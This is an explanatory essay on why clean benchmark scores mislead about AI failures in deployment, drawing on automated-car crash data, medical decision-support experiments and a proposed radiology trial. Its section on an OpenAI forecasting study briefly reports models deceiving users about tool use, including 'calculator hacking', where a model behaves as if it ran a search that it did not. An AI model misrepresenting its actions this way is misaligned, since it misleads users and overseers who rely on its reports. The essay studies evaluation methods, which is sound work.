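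| Workplace | Share of cases at severity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 20%, 6%, 3%, 1% | 6% | 9% |
| B | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 13% |
| C | 40%, 0%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 12% | 13% |
| D | 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 36% | 22% |

The curves cross at 1.86 steps in all four workplaces. In workplace B, most cases are easy, but three-quarters of the machine's errors come from the 20% of cases at severities 3 and 4. In workplace C, most cases lie beyond the crossover, yet the machine makes fewer errors than the person because the person's lead at severity 2 is only one point.

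A later crossover doesn't guarantee fewer failures either. A second machine could also score 98% under clean conditions and stay ahead of the person beyond severity 3, but drop to 5% at severity 4. If 80% of cases are at severity 0 and 20% at severity 4, it would fail on 21% of all cases, compared with 16% for the original machine.

Crossovers are more useful for dividing up work. If staff can see how severe each case is, and all errors are equally harmful, the machine should take the cases below 1.86 steps and the person the rest. In workplace B, this would reduce the error rate to about 10%, lower than either has alone, provided people stay as accurate when they see only the harder cases.

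### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models why average scores mislead people who adopt AI. "Artificial jagged intelligence" is his term for AI's uneven performance across similar-looking tasks. He compares such a system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the 8-metre spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The 5-metre average would mislead a walker who considers anything up to 6 metres safe.

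In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at random points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points u and v, it estimates the answer to a task x with an expected squared error of

(x − u)(v − x) / (v − u)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls into a gap with an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps cover more of the line. This doubles the expected error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). A better AI has a larger λ and makes fewer errors everywhere, but the ratio between the two expected errors stays at 2.

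Users who can't tell which tasks are risky should adopt the AI only if its expected error is below a limit that depends on the stakes. At that limit, they gain nothing on average by adopting it, but if they could see the expected error for each task and used the AI only where it was low enough, they would gain about a third of what a perfect AI would be worth to them, according to the model's formula.

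The factor of 2 depends on comparing users' tasks with a benchmark that counts every gap once. A benchmark of randomly sampled real tasks would not have this bias. The revised version of the paper, Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes a more general claim: losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. For degradation curves, this follows from

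error rate in use − error rate on the benchmark = sum of (share in use − share on the benchmark) × error rate

On a benchmark with equal numbers of cases at the five severities, the machine would have an error rate of 28% and the person 19%. These averages would mislead the managers of workplace A, where the machine does better because most cases are easy, just as a clean score would mislead those of workplace D. Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task so that organisations can apply their own weights. Publishing error rates at each severity would serve the same purpose.

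### Automated cars at dusk

Driving is one of the few fields with large records of failures by both people and machines. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or similar places, days of the week and times of day. They calculated odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means a condition was more common in the automated cars' crashes than in the human drivers'.

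| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Driving straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated cars are generally safer than human drivers but crash more often at dawn and dusk and when turning. This would be a crossover with practical consequences, but the study's odds ratios can't establish it because they compare crashes with other crashes, without data on the miles driven in each condition. Suppose people have 5 crashes per million miles at any time of day, while automated cars have 1 at dawn and dusk and 0.2 at other times. If both drove at the same hours, the odds ratio for dawn and dusk would be 5, even though the automated cars' crash rate at those times would be a fifth of the human rate.

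The dawn and dusk result also depends heavily on the matching. In the unmatched data, 3.5% of crashes involving automation happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of crashes of human-driven cars. The 3.5% includes cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise. Matching by time of day removes much of the difference between dusk and daylight, so the ratio of 5.25 may be based on few crashes. Some of the recorded crashes of highly automated cars also happened while a person was driving, including 72% of the 67 crashes in which such a car hit a human-driven one from behind.

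Newer data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, include mileage. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

A rough calculation shows what the odds ratios would mean for cars with 82% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. If 4.9% of human drivers' crashes happen at dawn or dusk, an odds ratio of 5.25 puts the automated cars' share at 21%. They would then have 22% fewer crashes than people at dawn and dusk, or 31% more at the upper end of the interval. For turning, they would have only about half as many crashes as people even at the upper end. The two sources cover different companies, years and types of crash,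 so this can't show how safe Waymo's cars are at dusk. It does show that, with an odds ratio of 5, automated cars could still crash less than people at dusk, though by a smaller margin than usual.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines turning more carefully, covering only driverless operation between 2021 and 2024 and separating turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. It also describes an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. That result is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in turning, although many intersection crashes involve no turn by the automated car.

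Self-driving cars also compare well with human drivers on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids.

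All these comparisons are averages over the conditions in which the cars drove, so they leave out any snowstorm in which the cars stayed off the road. Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, and the latest figures cover five metropolitan areas. The figures are strong evidence that the service is safer than human driving where it operates, but they don't show how bad the weather or light would have to get before human drivers were safer.

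### Counting failures and counting miles

Even for cars, exposure is hard to measure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the US had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew to about 3.3 times its 2024 level, so the number of incidents almost doubled even though the rate fell by more than 40%. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents could have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

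Nobody had published the total mileage for 2025, so the paper estimated it from Waymo's announced milestones and its share of the market. For that share, the paper averaged two sources' figures, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these figures would change the 2025 rate to about 4.3 or 7.4 incidents per million miles. Either rate would still be lower than the 2024 rate, but this uncertainty could easily reverse a close comparison between two systems.

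The incidents and the miles should also come from the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, slightly below the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the paper warns that its incidents come from several jurisdictions and its miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses and software faults, which nobody would report to the police if a person were driving. Both problems make the automated cars look worse than they are, though incidents missing from the database would have the opposite effect.

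Mileage broken down by severity of conditions would be even more useful. To predict failures from a degradation curve, an analyst needs to know how many miles were driven in rain, at dusk or in heavy traffic, and none of these totals shows that.

### Scores that didn't carry over

Some medical tools have done worse in use than their scores suggested. Many US hospitals adopted a program from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Scientific American, later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better. The model can be fairly inaccurate and still improve outcomes, since its warnings may prompt staff to check on a patient in time.

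*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gave medical AI models with similar leaderboard scores five stress tests, which included removing an image, swapping one image for another and changing the question's format. The models' results varied widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

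To show that a stress test predicts deployment failures better than a clean score does, a study would have to measure the stress results first and count the failures later.

A better model's lead can also nearly disappear without a reversal. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) compared XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with simple logistic regression. When test cases were a random sample of the data, XGBoost scored 0.978 and logistic regression 0.769 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On later data, their losses were 7,521 and 7,579, a difference of less than 1%. A buyer who looked only for a crossover would have missed this change, because XGBoost still did slightly better.

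The same study found that the more the models' risk scores varied in the later data, the less their performance declined. Variation in the data available before deployment did not predict the decline, so the pattern was useful only in hindsight. A study of crossover points could have the same problem if it measured severity with information that nobody has in advance.

### When a person is the backup

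In risky jobs, a person usually works alongside the machine and is supposed to catch its mistakes. Failures then depend on how the two perform together, which is a third curve to measure. Engineers at Ohio State University have been developing a way to measure it, called Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes testing a person and a machine as one system while the challenge increases, to anticipate how they will respond to situations that nobody tested. The engineers plot performance against challenge on Joint Performance Graphs to locate the point where a team becomes brittle.

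Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, whose work on brittleness came up in the first section, ran a large test of this kind with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the set-up. Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. High concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others counted as good performance. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

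1. without AI
2. with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency
3. with notes by the AI that highlighted relevant data
4. with both the prediction and the notes

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports on a study in which the AI's predictions ranged from accurate through mediocre to badly misleading. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

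These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI, measured by the gap in their average concern. If they averaged 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap would be 4 points. A 100% loss on an emergency would then lower their concern from 7 to 3, leaving them no more worried about that patient than about one in no danger.

People were therefore a poor backup for the algorithm. It struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, so an evaluator with separate curves for the two would have expected participants to correct it there. But misleading predictions led them to misjudge even these easy cases. If they had ignored bad predictions, the joint curve would never have fallen below the curve for people working alone. The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell good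 predictions from bad ones, and the researchers don't think laziness was the cause.

Adding the AI's notes to its prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed the effect of the notes. A different display might therefore have done less harm.

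Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often nurses see misleading predictions. If its most accurate predictions improved performance by 60%, its most misleading ones worsened it by 108%, and it gave no others, it would do more good than harm as long as fewer than 36% were misleading. If a drop in performance mattered ten times as much as an equal improvement, the limit would be about 5%. The experiment measured the effect of bad predictions but not how often nurses would see them on a ward. Most participants were students, and they judged past cases, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

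A smaller experiment with medical students found a similar imbalance. According to EndoAI (2026), Da Teng and colleagues assigned 111 students to three groups of 37. Each group answered 25 exam questions with either no explanations, correct AI explanations or misleading ones. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

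A tool that can mislead people may still do good. In a trial, CONCERN, an early-warning system that uses nurses' observations, shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Patients monitored by the system were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on its warnings. The benefit came from what nurses and doctors did with the information, so neither the system's clean score nor a crossover between it and the nurses would have predicted it.

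### Forecasts made before release

No published study appears to have compared crossover points with leaderboard ranks as predictors of later failures. The closest is an OpenAI study that compared forecasts based on ordinary use with forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last reply with one written by a new model. Automated graders counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts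 before looking at the results.

The alternative forecast used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. These resemble a test at high severity only, while the replayed conversations include each severity roughly as often as users produce it. Among kinds of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 92% of cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 54%, which is close to chance. These percentages appear to represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the sample is small, but the result supports weighting by exposure.

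For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model worked about as well as forecasting from replayed conversations. This much simpler forecast was worse in 11 of the 20 categories but no worse on the overall score. It was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The replayed conversations gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

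The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model. So a good estimate of exposure may not help much if the system behaves differently in the test than in deployment.

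Replaying ordinary conversations is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has a 90% chance of missing it. Finding such failures still requires tests under severe conditions, with results weighted by how often those conditions occur. The study had no human participants and no severity scale, so it can't show whether a crossover point would have improved the forecasts.

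### A test that could settle the question

A direct test needs a task that both people and AI systems do, under conditions whose severity software can record before anyone knows the outcome. Reading chest X-rays would be suitable, with image quality as the measure of severity. Researchers would choose a group of radiologists and several AI systems that score differently on clean images, then measure each one's degradation curve on the same set of images. They would then track the radiologists and AI systems at many hospitals for six months.

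Every prediction must be on record before the follow-up begins. The simplest is that whoever has the higher clean score will make fewer errors everywhere. A crossover predicts nothing without a rule for using it, so the test has to supply one. A reasonable choice is to back whoever is ahead at the severity of the hospital's median case. The third predictor weights each curve by the hospital's mix of image quality in the previous three months. Applied to the four workplaces at the start of this section, the predictors would favour:

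| Predictor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Crossover and median case | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Exposure-weighted curve | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |

The clean score and the crossover rule are each right in two of the four. The weighted curve is right in all four, but only because the example assumes the curves and the case mix are known exactly. A real test would show whether laboratory curves are accurate enough in hospitals for the weighted curve to still do better than the other two.

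The comparison should include two more forecasts. One assumes that each performer's error rate will stay the same as in the previous period, a forecast that was very hard to beat at OpenAI. The other comes from testing every performer on a random sample of the hospital's own images. This sample should be no larger than the number of images per hospital used to measure the curves, because otherwise one method would win just by using more data. Local testing is the obvious choice for a single hospital, but many hospitals can reuse the same curves with their own weights.

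The researchers also have to define failure in advance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying requests by the failure rate, and finds that the comparison between models depends on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1%. For X-rays, the researchers need to count missed tumours and false alarms separately, or agree on a weight for each.

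The main score would be the share of comparisons in which each method correctly predicted who would make fewer errors. A second score would measure how close the predicted error rates were to the actual ones, because a hospital may need to know whether to expect ten missed tumours or a hundred. A leaderboard rank does not include an error rate, but researchers can estimate one from how earlier systems' scores related to their failures, as Williams and colleagues did for the difficult prompts.

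Only comparisons on which two methods disagree help to decide between them. If the weighted curve were right in 75% of its disagreements with the clean score, about 30 disagreements would give a good chance of detecting its advantage. If the two methods disagreed in 30% of comparisons, finding 30 disagreements would take about 100 comparisons, preferably each from a different hospital. Each hospital also needs many cases. In workplace B, where the error rates are 15% and 13%, the gap would reach twice its standard error after about 2,400 cases, if the machine and the person made their errors independently.

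Selective use could ruin the comparison. Suppose staff in workplace D gave the machine only the cases at severities 0 and 1 and kept the rest. The machine would make errors in 4% of its cases and the people in 26% of theirs, although people do better than the machine on the full mix. To avoid this, every system should read every image without anyone seeing its answers. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment and recommends it for measuring how a system performs locally. The developers would have to leave the systems unchanged throughout. Reviewers would have to check a random sample of readings without knowing whether each came from a person or a machine, so that errors by one group weren't more likely to be found than errors by the other.

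Silent deployment also removes the effect of human monitoring, which helps in comparing the curves but leaves out part of real use. Once staff act on a system's answers, they may correct its errors or adopt them, and their actions may change the patient's outcome. A second phase could therefore randomly assign some hospitals to show radiologists the system's answers and others to keep them hidden. Before this phase, the researchers would measure a joint curve for radiologists working with each system and use it to make new predictions. If the joint curve predicted failures well and the separate curves didn't, a crossover between person and machine would be the wrong thing to measure wherever the two work together.
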